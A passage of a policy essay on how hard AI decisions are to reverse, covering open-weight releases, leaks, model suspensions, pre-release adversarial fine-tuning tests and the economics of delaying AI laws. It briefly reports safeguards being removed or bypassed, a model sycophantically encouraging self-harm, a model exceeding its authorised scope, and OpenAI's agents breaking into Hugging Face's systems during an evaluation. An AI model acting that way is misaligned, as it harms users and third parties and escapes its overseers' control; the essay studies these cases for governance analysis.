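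*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that when individual researchers withdraw, they slow safety research more than capability research. Safety researchers are a small minority, so the rest of the field continues almost as fast without them. Those who withdraw lose criticism from colleagues, and the engineers who build the most advanced systems never see their work. The post also quotes someone involved in MIRI's policy who later thought that the institute had been "overly cautious" and had lacked the evidence to justify its caution. The post's argument doesn't apply to a government limit on capability research, because that would also bind people who don't worry about the risks. The obvious remedy for reckless publication is therefore a law, which people who consider policy riskier than research wanted to avoid.

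Secrecy also harms newcomers. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied to *The Security Mindset* that newcomers greatly overestimate the harm their first papers could do, and that the anxiety drives some of them out of the field. The post's author later agreed and said the fear of advancing capabilities had held back their own progress. Another commenter, who was seriously worried about acceleration, also agreed but thought experienced researchers with real insight into how to build general AI should be more careful.

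The worry has recently widened beyond methods that improve a model. In comments from October 2025 reproduced in *Quotes*, a collection on how safety work can backfire, Holden Karnofsky warned that a promising alignment technique might draw people away from a better one, or make them think the problem was solved. The collection also quotes Wei Dai, who argues that company leaders tend to hold back a product while they can see something wrong with it, so researchers who fix the visible faults bring its release forward and leave less time to fix the faults leaders don't notice. RLHF fits his description well, since it mostly fixed things any customer would have complained about.

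Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly decided case by case what to publish. Much safety work stayed public, including DeepMind's interpretability tools and METR's analysis code, though METR published only some of its test tasks. Bucknall and colleagues considered which subjects rival countries could safely work on together. They judged shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems particularly suitable, but warned that tests of whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons could reveal sensitive information.

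Sorting research by subject in this way would probably not have stopped RLHF in 2017, when it was a paper about simulated robots and video games. A better opportunity came in early 2022, when OpenAI had the InstructGPT results but had not yet published them. Keeping them private would have slowed competitors somewhat, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT, and outside safety researchers would have known less about how OpenAI trained it.

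## Released model weights and hosted models

A training method such as RLHF can spread as an idea, but a trained model spreads only if somebody shares the file containing its weights. Developers can therefore stop a model from spreading more easily than an idea, as long as they act before anyone else has the file. After that, a released model is arguably harder to take back than anything else technical researchers produce.

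### Why nobody can recall a weights file

Anyone who has a model's weights file can run the model with free software and suitable hardware, without contacting the developer, even if the developer has gone out of business. Copies are nearly free to make and work exactly like the original, and most are on private computers the developer doesn't know about. Released weights are therefore harder to recall than faulty cars, because a carmaker has records of its buyers and most of them want the repair, while someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to comply with a recall.

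According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model from their sites, which makes it significantly harder for many casual malicious users to get. Determined people can still get it from someone who saved a copy or uploaded it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and companies that built products on the faulty version inherit its flaws.

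The developer also loses control over how people use the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the weights can switch off external filters and, with enough further training, remove any safeguard built into the model. They think technical defences can only make this take more work. People have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

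### GPT-2, released in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, says the company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. OpenAI published the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside partners looked for signs of misuse and found very few.

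Staging let OpenAI reconsider before releasing each new version, but nobody could withdraw a version once it was out. In August OpenAI still planned to publish the full model, but said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that. OpenAI kept some of what Schubert and Garfinkel call option value, but it delayed the full release by nine months.

A weakness of staged release is that the company has to decide whether to release the full model based on what it learned from a smaller one. The August version of GPT-2 was half the size of the full model and might have been too weak for the misuse OpenAI feared. Waiting can also become pointless if other developers release larger language models, as they had by November. OpenAI then released the full model, partly to help people detect GPT-2's output and partly to give the field an example of a complete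 staged release.

### LLaMA and the approved researchers

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users copy pieces of a file from one another's computers.

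Users soon also put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent copyright takedown requests. Vice reported that one GitHub copy had gone offline and that the head of Hugging Face had warned users not to upload the weights. Takedown requests work when a company controls the server, but no company controlled the BitTorrent copies, so anyone who wanted LLaMA could still get it.

Meta's plan depended on every recipient keeping the file private. If 1,000 people receive a file and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one will is 63 percent. This is the unilateralist's curse again, but here the recipients were the ones who could act alone.

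A company can avoid this problem by letting people use a model on its servers before it shares the weights. Stability AI did that with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper adds that substantial research on a system's effects on society generally takes weeks, months or years.

### Removing Stable Diffusion 1.5

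There was later an attempt to withdraw Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION, a huge index of online images used to train image generators, contained links to sexual images of children. The organisation behind the index took it down at once and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with more than 2,000 links removed. But this did not change the models already trained on the old index, and David Thiel, one of the researchers, said the next step was to withdraw those too.

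The Stanford team had identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway ML removed it from Hugging Face in late August 2024, days after another researcher asked why it was still there. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

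By September 7, a community account on the same site, Hugging Face, was offering the model again. In November 2025, the site showed a count of 2.36 million next to it, apparently of downloads. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, another re-upload, describes its file as "hash-identical" to Runway's, meaning that digital fingerprints calculated from the two files match. A third copy was still online in August 2026, with Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* attached.

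Runway's removal mostly inconvenienced people whose software pointed to the old page. But it is a weak test of what hosting sites can do, because Hugging Face left the other copies up. If the site had deleted those too, casual users might have given up, but people who had already saved the file would have been unaffected.

### Suspending a hosted model

A provider can withdraw a hosted model much faster, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. A script that Willison (2026) ran to query Fable about once a minute stopped getting answers at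 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order.

The government had acted after hearing that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

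Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small, included Kimi K2.7 in its list of weaker models. The Chinese company behind Kimi K2.7 had published the weights of earlier Kimi models, and no government could have switched off all the copies of those earlier models in an evening.

The suspension was also easy to reverse, which matters if it was a mistake. Users lost access for almost three weeks and could do nothing about it, a risk that people who run open weights on their own machines don't face. As with Biden's executive order, whoever has the power to end something can also use that power to end something useful.

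Providers can also return a hosted model to an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not take back and that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

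A company loses least when it stops before release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No customer lost anything, and OpenAI could still release the model later.

Suspending a model only prevents further use. Fable's users kept whatever it had written in its first three days, and a competitor could have saved its answers to train another model. OpenAI's rollback didn't help anyone GPT-4o had already encouraged to hurt themselves. Withholding a model from release doesn't prevent accidents inside the company either. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

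A hosted model becomes much like an open-weight one if someone steals its weights. The provider can shut down its servers, but the thief still has a working copy and may publish it. Releasing a hosted model is therefore reversible only while the provider keeps the weights secure, and RAND judged that providers' security could not yet stop the most capable states.

### How far time reverses a release

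Released weights should matter less as people move to newer models, and newer open models arrive quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It put the average gap at 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

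The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. In July, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months in the institute's earlier tests. But on Epoch's measure of general ability, the gap widened slightly after October 2025, so it isn't clear whether open models are catching up.

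Because these lags are short, a company that publishes a leading open model is responsible only for making its capabilities openly available sooner, probably by some months, as with RLHF. But if the pattern continues, a company that keeps a dangerous capability on its own servers can expect someone else to publish comparable weights within about a year, after which suspending its own model no longer takes the capability away from anyone.

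Whether old weights become harmless depends on the kind of harm. In cybersecurity, an old model will often find flaws that newer models have already helped to fix. But a model good enough to help a novice make a known biological weapon will be just as good in ten years, whatever newer models can do. That risk will fall only if people build other defences, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

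Image generators have already caused this kind of lasting harm. Comfy-Org describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several major upgrades behind, but offenders don't need the latest model to make abuse images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images. If the harm fades at 0.05 a year instead of 0.5, the temporary harm from the weights in the worked example rises from 25 units to 205, compared with 125 for the bad law.

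Old weights may also become more dangerous for a while. As chips get cheaper and people find better ways to train a model further or connect it to other software, they may get more out of the weights than the developer could at release.

### What one more release adds

Developers who publish weights often defend the decision by pointing to its marginal risk:

Marginal risk = expected harm if they publish the weights − expected harm if they don't

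The second term covers what people could do anyway with search engines, textbooks, hosted models and existing open weights. If an equally capable model is already public, publishing another adds little harm. Anthropic reasoned the same way about Fable 5 when it pointed out that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

This reasoning works for a single release, but a series of releases can each pass the test while the total risk keeps rising. Suppose the best public model succeeds at 20 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, and ten companies in turn publish models that are each 3 percentage points better than the last. Every company can truthfully report that it added very little, yet by the end public models succeed at 50 percent. A government could order the last few models withdrawn if they were hosted, but it can't undo any of the releases if the weights are public.

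A hosted model that can do dangerous things may later be withdrawn or given better safeguards, but published weights remain available. A developer who justifies an open release by pointing to an equally capable hosted model therefore understates the risk the release adds.

Open weights also help research in ways that hosted models can't easily match. Interpretability researchers need to see the numbers inside a model, which providers of hosted models rarely show to outsiders. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. The permanence that makes a bad release hard to undo also lets researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same file years later, so they can still check and correct a mistaken finding after a provider would have retired a hosted model.

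Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most hospitals.

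*Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. The record does suggest that models released by then had not made catastrophe easy, but it is weak evidence about more capable ones. Governments can test those after publication, as the US centre CAISI did with GLM-5.2. CAISI judged that the model probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, though significantly weaker ones than the best closed American models. If the result had been alarming, officials could have warned people but could not have recalled the model.

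### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI could not rely on suspending them later, so before release it tried to estimate how much damage a skilled attacker could do with the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests.

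Developers of open models had usually reported how often the published version refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a model that users can alter. Wallace and colleagues instead tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, and could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own best training methods, they made altered versions that no longer refused and were as capable in biology or hacking as they could make them.

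According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to the "High" level of the company's safety framework. In biology, a model at this level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

On the first question, the team compared the altered versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High:

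- In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was good at answering written questions but fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.
- In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test, and the extra training made little difference. In simulated computer networks, none of the models completed a task without hints.

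OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

On the second question, the team found that on most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored as well, or nearly as well, as the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered version generally did better than the other open models, but the team had not given those models the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerated its lead. The team concluded that the release might slightly increase biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss, but OpenAI kept the altered versions private.

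OpenAI's testing was a serious attempt to judge an irreversible step in advance. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, with help from the nonprofit SecureBio on some of the biology tests. Most tests used harmless tasks in place of the steps an attacker would take. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and that more elaborate software might have made the model perform better. They also warn that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of small advances could take open models to dangerous levels.

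The margin may not have been large, since OpenAI had treated its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, weeks before it released gpt-oss. Tests like these also measure only what people can do with a model using the methods of the time. If someone finds a much better method in 2028, OpenAI can add safeguards to its hosted models but not to the copies of gpt-oss. A developer should therefore want a wider safety margin before publishing a model's weights than before hosting the same model.

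### What safety projects release

Safety projects typically produce a paper, some code, a benchmark or a small model trained to misbehave for study, rather than a model like gpt-oss. Others make tools for models that are already public, as DeepMind did with Gemma Scope 2. Nobody can recall these files either, but most add so little to what people can already do that it hardly matters. The danger of releasing a frontier model is therefore a poor reason to call technical safety work in general riskier than policy work.

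Projects that make a model more dangerous in order to measure the risk deserve more caution, because one theft or careless upload could make the altered weights public. OpenAI described its method for gpt-oss only in outline and did not release the altered weights, but a small university group might have weaker security. A donor can ask applicants what files they will create and who will have copies.

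Safety research can also influence what companies release. Suppose researchers develop a way to make published weights harder to misuse, and a company therefore publishes a model that it would otherwise have kept on its own servers. If someone later defeats the method, the researchers can correct their paper, but the company can't recall the weights. The company made the decision, so the researchers bear only part of the responsibility. They can reduce the risk by inviting outsiders to attack the method before any company relies on it, and by reporting how much effort it took to break.

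## Whether laws that are hard to undo should be made later

Flynn concluded in 2017, roughly, that if a bad law is hard to remove, it seems sensible to pass nothing until people know more. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1970s, mostly in work on land and pollution. They found a good reason to wait before doing something permanent, but this reason can disappear if something else becomes permanent during the wait.

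### The value of deciding later

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the decision whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody knows how much people will value it later. Building on the land destroys the wilderness permanently, while someone who waits can still build next year and may know more by then. Arrow and Fisher showed that the chance to learn strengthens the case for waiting, even for people who don't mind taking risks. Claude Henry, a French economist, published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

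Economists call this advantage quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of the information someone gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. It is similar to the option value Schubert and Garfinkel wrote about.

Waiting to develop a wilderness leaves the choice open, because the forest will still be there next year. When a legislature postpones an AI law, though, companies keep building and releasing models in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher's argument applies at least as well to publishing a model's weights as to passing a law, because a company that holds the weights back can still publish them later.

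### A rule with an even chance of being right

An invented example shows how the two kinds of permanence interact. Lawmakers are considering a rule that has a 50 percent chance of being right. Compared with having no rule, it gains 20 units a period if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. There are two periods, and everyone learns the truth after the first. In any period when lawmakers don't yet know the truth, the rule's expected value is

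0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5.

If lawmakers can repeal the rule, passing it now brings 5 units in the first period. In the second period, they keep the rule if it is right and repeal it if it is wrong, which brings 0.5 × 20, or 10 units. If they wait, they gain nothing in the first period and 10 units in the second, because they pass the rule only if it has turned out to be right.

| Situation | Acting now | Waiting |
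|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers can repeal the rule | 5 + 10 = 15 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Lawmakers cannot repeal the rule | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| They cannot repeal it, and a release during the wait halves what a later rule can gain | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

A permanent rule is worth 5 units less than a repealable one, because lawmakers must keep it in the second period even if it is wrong. They gain the same amount by starting a period early, so passing the permanent rule now is exactly as good as waiting.

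The last row adds a technical decision that nobody can reverse. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights while lawmakers wait, which cuts the possible gain from a right rule from 20 units to 10. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 10, or 5 units, so acting now is worth more even though the rule is permanent.

This assumes the rule would have prevented the release. If the weights come from a country where the rule doesn't apply, the gain also falls for lawmakers who acted early. A permanent rule then brings 5 units in the first period and nothing on average in the second, so the two choices tie again at 5.

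The rule must also be expected to do more good than harm. If it had a 30 percent chance of being right, it would lose 1 unit on average in the first period. Passing it now would then be worth 5 units and waiting would be worth 6, even if lawmakers could repeal it later without any loss.

### When both the policy and the harm are hard to reverse

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, working paper 1998, journal version 2000) argued that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". A power company that installs filters on its chimneys cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, which is a reason to act. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both kinds of irreversibility.

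*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) quantifies this with a model much like the example above. A policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years everyone will learn whether the figure is $10 or $30 from then on, with equal odds of each. On average the policy prevents $2.5 billion of damage, so under an ordinary analysis it should be adopted at once. Waiting ten years is slightly better, but small changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

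| Assumption | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | Wait | $87 million |
| 1 percent of the pollution disappears each year instead of 2 percent | Act now | $162 million |
| Society can recover 90 percent of the cost if it reverses the policy | Act now | $98 million |
| Later damage is $0 or $40 a ton instead of $10 or $30 | Wait | $506 million |

In the last row, the possibility of greater damage is not a reason to act, because the average damage is the same as before. Only the amount society would regret spending the $2 billion if the pollution proved harmless has changed. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". For AI, it means that wide disagreement about the danger is not in itself a reason to hurry. People who want early action need to argue that the expected harm is high or that it would last.

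In the 1998 model, where lawmakers can act at any moment, more uncertainty always led to longer delays, though the effect was smaller when pollution lasted longer. Pindyck explained that adopting a policy commits society to its whole future cost, while a short delay adds only a little more pollution. That reasoning fits emissions better than AI model releases, because a single release during a short delay can do most of the damage. A later note, *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, found an error in the published paper's treatment of damage that grows with the square of pollution, but confirmed the result for damage that grows in proportion to pollution.

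How much of a law's cost society can recover by repealing it depends on the kind of law. Pindyck notes that society can recover part of the cost if it consists of yearly spending that would stop on repeal. In his example, the option to reverse is worth something only if society can recover more than 62.5 percent of the cost. A rule that forced a company to rebuild its data centres would not pass that test. A duty to send the government regular reports probably would, since most of the expense is staff time that the company saves once the duty ends.

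Lawmakers can also pass a weaker rule first. The original argument for waiting is clearest when the choice is all or nothing, although *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it applies more widely than economists had generally recognised. In Pindyck's model, the government could choose how far to cut emissions. Waiting was better by $68 million if the first ton cost $4,000 to eliminate, but an immediate cut was better by $76 million if it cost $1,000. A cheap first step can therefore be worth taking early even when the whole programme is not.

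### Whether lawmakers can still act later

The two-period example understates the harm of permanence, because a wrong rule does damage for only one period after people discover the mistake. The case for delay is strongest when the rule would last longer. Over ten periods, a permanent rule is worth 10 × 5, or 50, while waiting is worth 9 × 10, or 90. Acting now does as well as waiting only if lawmakers are about 89 percent likely to repeal a wrong rule as soon as they learn the truth.

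But it assumes that lawmakers are certain to pass a right rule later, and they often don't. If the chance is only 50 percent, waiting is worth 45, which is less than the 50 from acting now even if the rule can never be repealed. If lawmakers also have a 50 percent chance of repealing a wrong rule, acting now is worth 72.5 and waiting is still worth 45. Whenever those two chances are equal, acting now is worth more, provided the rule has a positive expected value in each period. The difficulty of repeal is therefore a reason to wait only if passing the law later would be easier than repealing it.

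Freitas-Groff's referendum data suggest that passing a law later is somewhat easier than repealing one. About 40 percent of narrowly defeated measures were in operation a century later, and about 20 percent of narrowly passed ones were not. If we use those figures as the chances of later passage and later repeal, acting now is worth 59 units in the ten-period example and waiting is worth 36. The figures are only rough estimates of those chances, because the data mix good laws with bad ones and the changes took decades. Still, people who cite the persistence of laws as a reason for delay should consider that legislatures are slow to adopt laws too.

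Passing a law may also become harder as a technology spreads. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in a 1980 book. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Waiting therefore gives lawmakers more evidence but makes the technology harder to control.

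Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes would be easy to find and correct, rather than regulating early on the basis of forecasts, which he distrusted. His advice applies to releasing AI models as much as to passing laws.

The history of regulation has examples for both sides. Winter and Bullock cite the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an early attempt to regulate home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They think the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet has aged better. But they also mention the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted ozone-destroying chemicals after industry had used them for decades, so late control is possible. Manufacturers' ability to develop substitutes helped, and users of a widely used AI model might be less willing to switch if a government wanted to withdraw it.

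### Acting without agreement on the goal

The calculations above need a rule with a positive expected value, and people in AI governance have often been unable to agree on one. Luke Muehlhauser led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large funder. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he reported that after hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced colleagues he had found "very little consensus" on which intermediate goals would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of catastrophe. He thought agreement had been harder to reach than in work on pandemics.

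He advised people to prepare to have influence later, for example by spending years building credibility in government or a leading company. He expected the most important decisions to fall in a period of perhaps 2 to 15 years, which he guessed would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Someone with experience and a good reputation by then could help whichever policy looked best.

His post also weakens the case for simply waiting, because waiting helps only if people learn something. Muehlhauser noted that several people, including himself, had tried to clarify the strategic questions, and that there might be even less agreement than a few years before. In the example, if lawmakers learn nothing by waiting, they know no more in the second period than in the first. Waiting is then worth 5 instead of 10, which is less than the 10 a permanent rule passed now is worth.

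In an April 2026 essay, Winter and Bullock proposed that governments prepare by spending heavily now on the ability to oversee AI, while avoiding strict rules. They think that AI has a real chance of becoming as consequential as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody can foresee its risks well, and that governments need years to build this ability. Their proposals include reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better hiring and stronger security for model weights. They call this "radical optionality" because they would accept almost any cost to taxpayers but hardly any harm to innovation.

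Their strategy matches the cheap first steps in Pindyck's model. They estimate that the reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government will have wasted some money if dangerous AI never arrives, but it will already have staff who understand the models if it does.

Winter and Bullock also apply the argument to laws that prevent regulation. In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress would probably not have reversed the moratorium or soon replaced the state laws with federal ones, because it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. People who worry about hard-to-reverse AI policy have the same reason to worry about a ban on regulation.

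The strategy's weak point is their confidence that a stronger regulator will use its powers sparingly. They accept that officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and answer that elected politicians should supervise those officials. They also left wider emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them. Collecting reports keeps future options open with few drawbacks. But if Clark is right that public authority rarely shrinks, the new agency that collects them, with its expert staff and access to company secrets, would itself be hard to undo. Readers' views of the strategy will depend on how likely they think the agency is to make unwise rules.

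### How much evidence to demand first

Others want strong evidence of harm before lawmakers do anything costly. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That autumn, seventeen researchers argued in a joint article that policies requiring a lot of commitment should also require strong evidence. Their argument is close to the option-value argument, because in both a heavier commitment is a stronger reason to wait.

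Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding evidence before regulating can prevent people from getting that evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

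They list fifteen such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United States and Britain each had only one, a government institute for testing AI. California has since required its largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

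Casper and colleagues base their case on how companies behave when nobody requires disclosure. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had turned hostile, although researchers could have learned from one. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If companies follow this advice, the evidence a legislature is waiting for may never be written down.

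Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. If a rule produces the information, waiting loses its main advantage. In the ten-period example, suppose nobody learns whether the main rule is right unless lawmakers require reports, which lower the first period's value by 1 unit. Lawmakers who require the reports and then pass the main rule only if it is right can expect 90 − 1, or 89 units. Passing a permanent rule immediately is worth 50, and passing it one period later without the reports is worth 45.

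Casper and colleagues are less convincing on the burden of process rules. They call the downside of a registration duty practically negligible because, at worst, some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. That is fair for registration, but Colorado's annual impact assessments were also process rules, and they were among the duties that businesses found heaviest and the legislature removed. American radiation rules show that firms may do far more than a rule requires because they fear enforcement. Since process rules can be burdensome, lawmakers should judge each one by how many firms it covers and what it makes them do.

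Opponents also fear that reports will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This is a good reply to people who ask for more evidence, but a weaker one to people who expect officials to treat ambiguous results as proof of danger. Anthropic's experience suggests that many test results will be ambiguous.

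### Sunset clauses

A legislature that wants to act early can include in the law a set occasion for correcting it. A sunset clause is the strongest way to do this, because the law lapses unless legislators vote to keep it. In the ten-period example, suppose the rule expires after the first period. If legislators renew it only when it is right, the rule is worth 5 + 90, or 95. If they renew it regardless of what they have learned, it is worth 50, the same as a permanent rule. It is also worth 50 if they always drop a wrong rule but renew a right one only half the time. A sunset clause therefore helps only if legislators use the renewal vote to tell good rules from bad ones.

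Colorado passed the first general sunset law for agencies in 1976, and more than thirty other American states followed within about five years. By 1990 roughly a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system and has closed dozens of agencies, though it often moved their work elsewhere, as Lewis found also happened with federal agencies. In Texas, a commission with permanent staff studies each agency before the deadline and proposes changes, so legislators can change an agency instead of only keeping it as it is or closing it.

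Congress routinely renewed surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, but later seriously reconsidered some of them. The act set an end date of December 31, 2005 for sixteen provisions. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent and extended the other two, which it then extended several more times. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed that officials were using one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the two provisions came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. Both provisions lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree.

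The scheduled sunset dates had not made the problem public, since most people knew nothing about the programme until the leak. But once people knew, the deadline helped critics, because supporters needed new votes to keep the powers. This fits Freitas-Groff's explanation that laws last because attention fades. A sunset puts the law back on the agenda, though legislators may still renew it without learning anything about how it works.

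A law with a time limit can also end without much reconsideration. The 1994 federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year limit and expired in September 2004 without a House vote on renewal. The interests that Moss described as able to block a bill can block a renewal just as easily. Sunsets therefore share some of the weakness of rules that a president can cancel with a signature, because good rules may disappear along with bad ones. Companies may also put off expensive preparations if they expect a rule to lapse.

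These cases are too few, and too different from AI, to show how often legislators seriously reconsider a law. They do suggest that legislators reconsider more seriously when someone has gathered evidence beforehand and when they can change part of a law without losing the rest. Under Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020, the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep the act's temporary powers, but it could only accept or reject them all together. In September 2020 it kept them by 330 votes to 24 after a 90-minute debate. Many of the powers lasted until the act's two-year limit in March 2022.

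### Reviews and adjustable thresholds

A mandatory review is less drastic than an expiry date, because the law stays in force if nobody acts on the findings. This keeps good rules from expiring by accident, but it also lets legislators ignore the report. California's legislators, for example, can ignore the yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions. Reviews should work better where the reviewer can also change the rule, as the European Commission can with the AI Act's compute threshold.

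Winter and Bullock use SB 1047's minimum training cost of $100 million as an example of a threshold that is hard to update when it is set by statute. A few months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for the base model behind it had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold fairly quickly, while legislators would have needed a new bill. But the threshold was probably there to reassure start-ups that the law would not apply to them, and they would have been less reassured if officials could change it.

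Adjustable numbers also don't help if the law's basic concepts are wrong. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models rather than the companies that make them, and the Commission cannot change that alone. Winter and Bullock point out that this already causes confusion over when a modified model counts as a new one. Even where a number is the problem, the power to adjust it helps only if someone uses it. The Commerce Department could have replaced the threshold in Biden's order but never did.

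The date of a review or sunset matters as much as its form. A review held before a law applies, like Colorado's rewrite, can rely only on forecasts. With a sunset three years after the duties began, legislators would have some evidence from companies and could still correct the law fairly early. A ten-year limit, like the one on the weapons ban, would keep a compute threshold in place through many generations of models.
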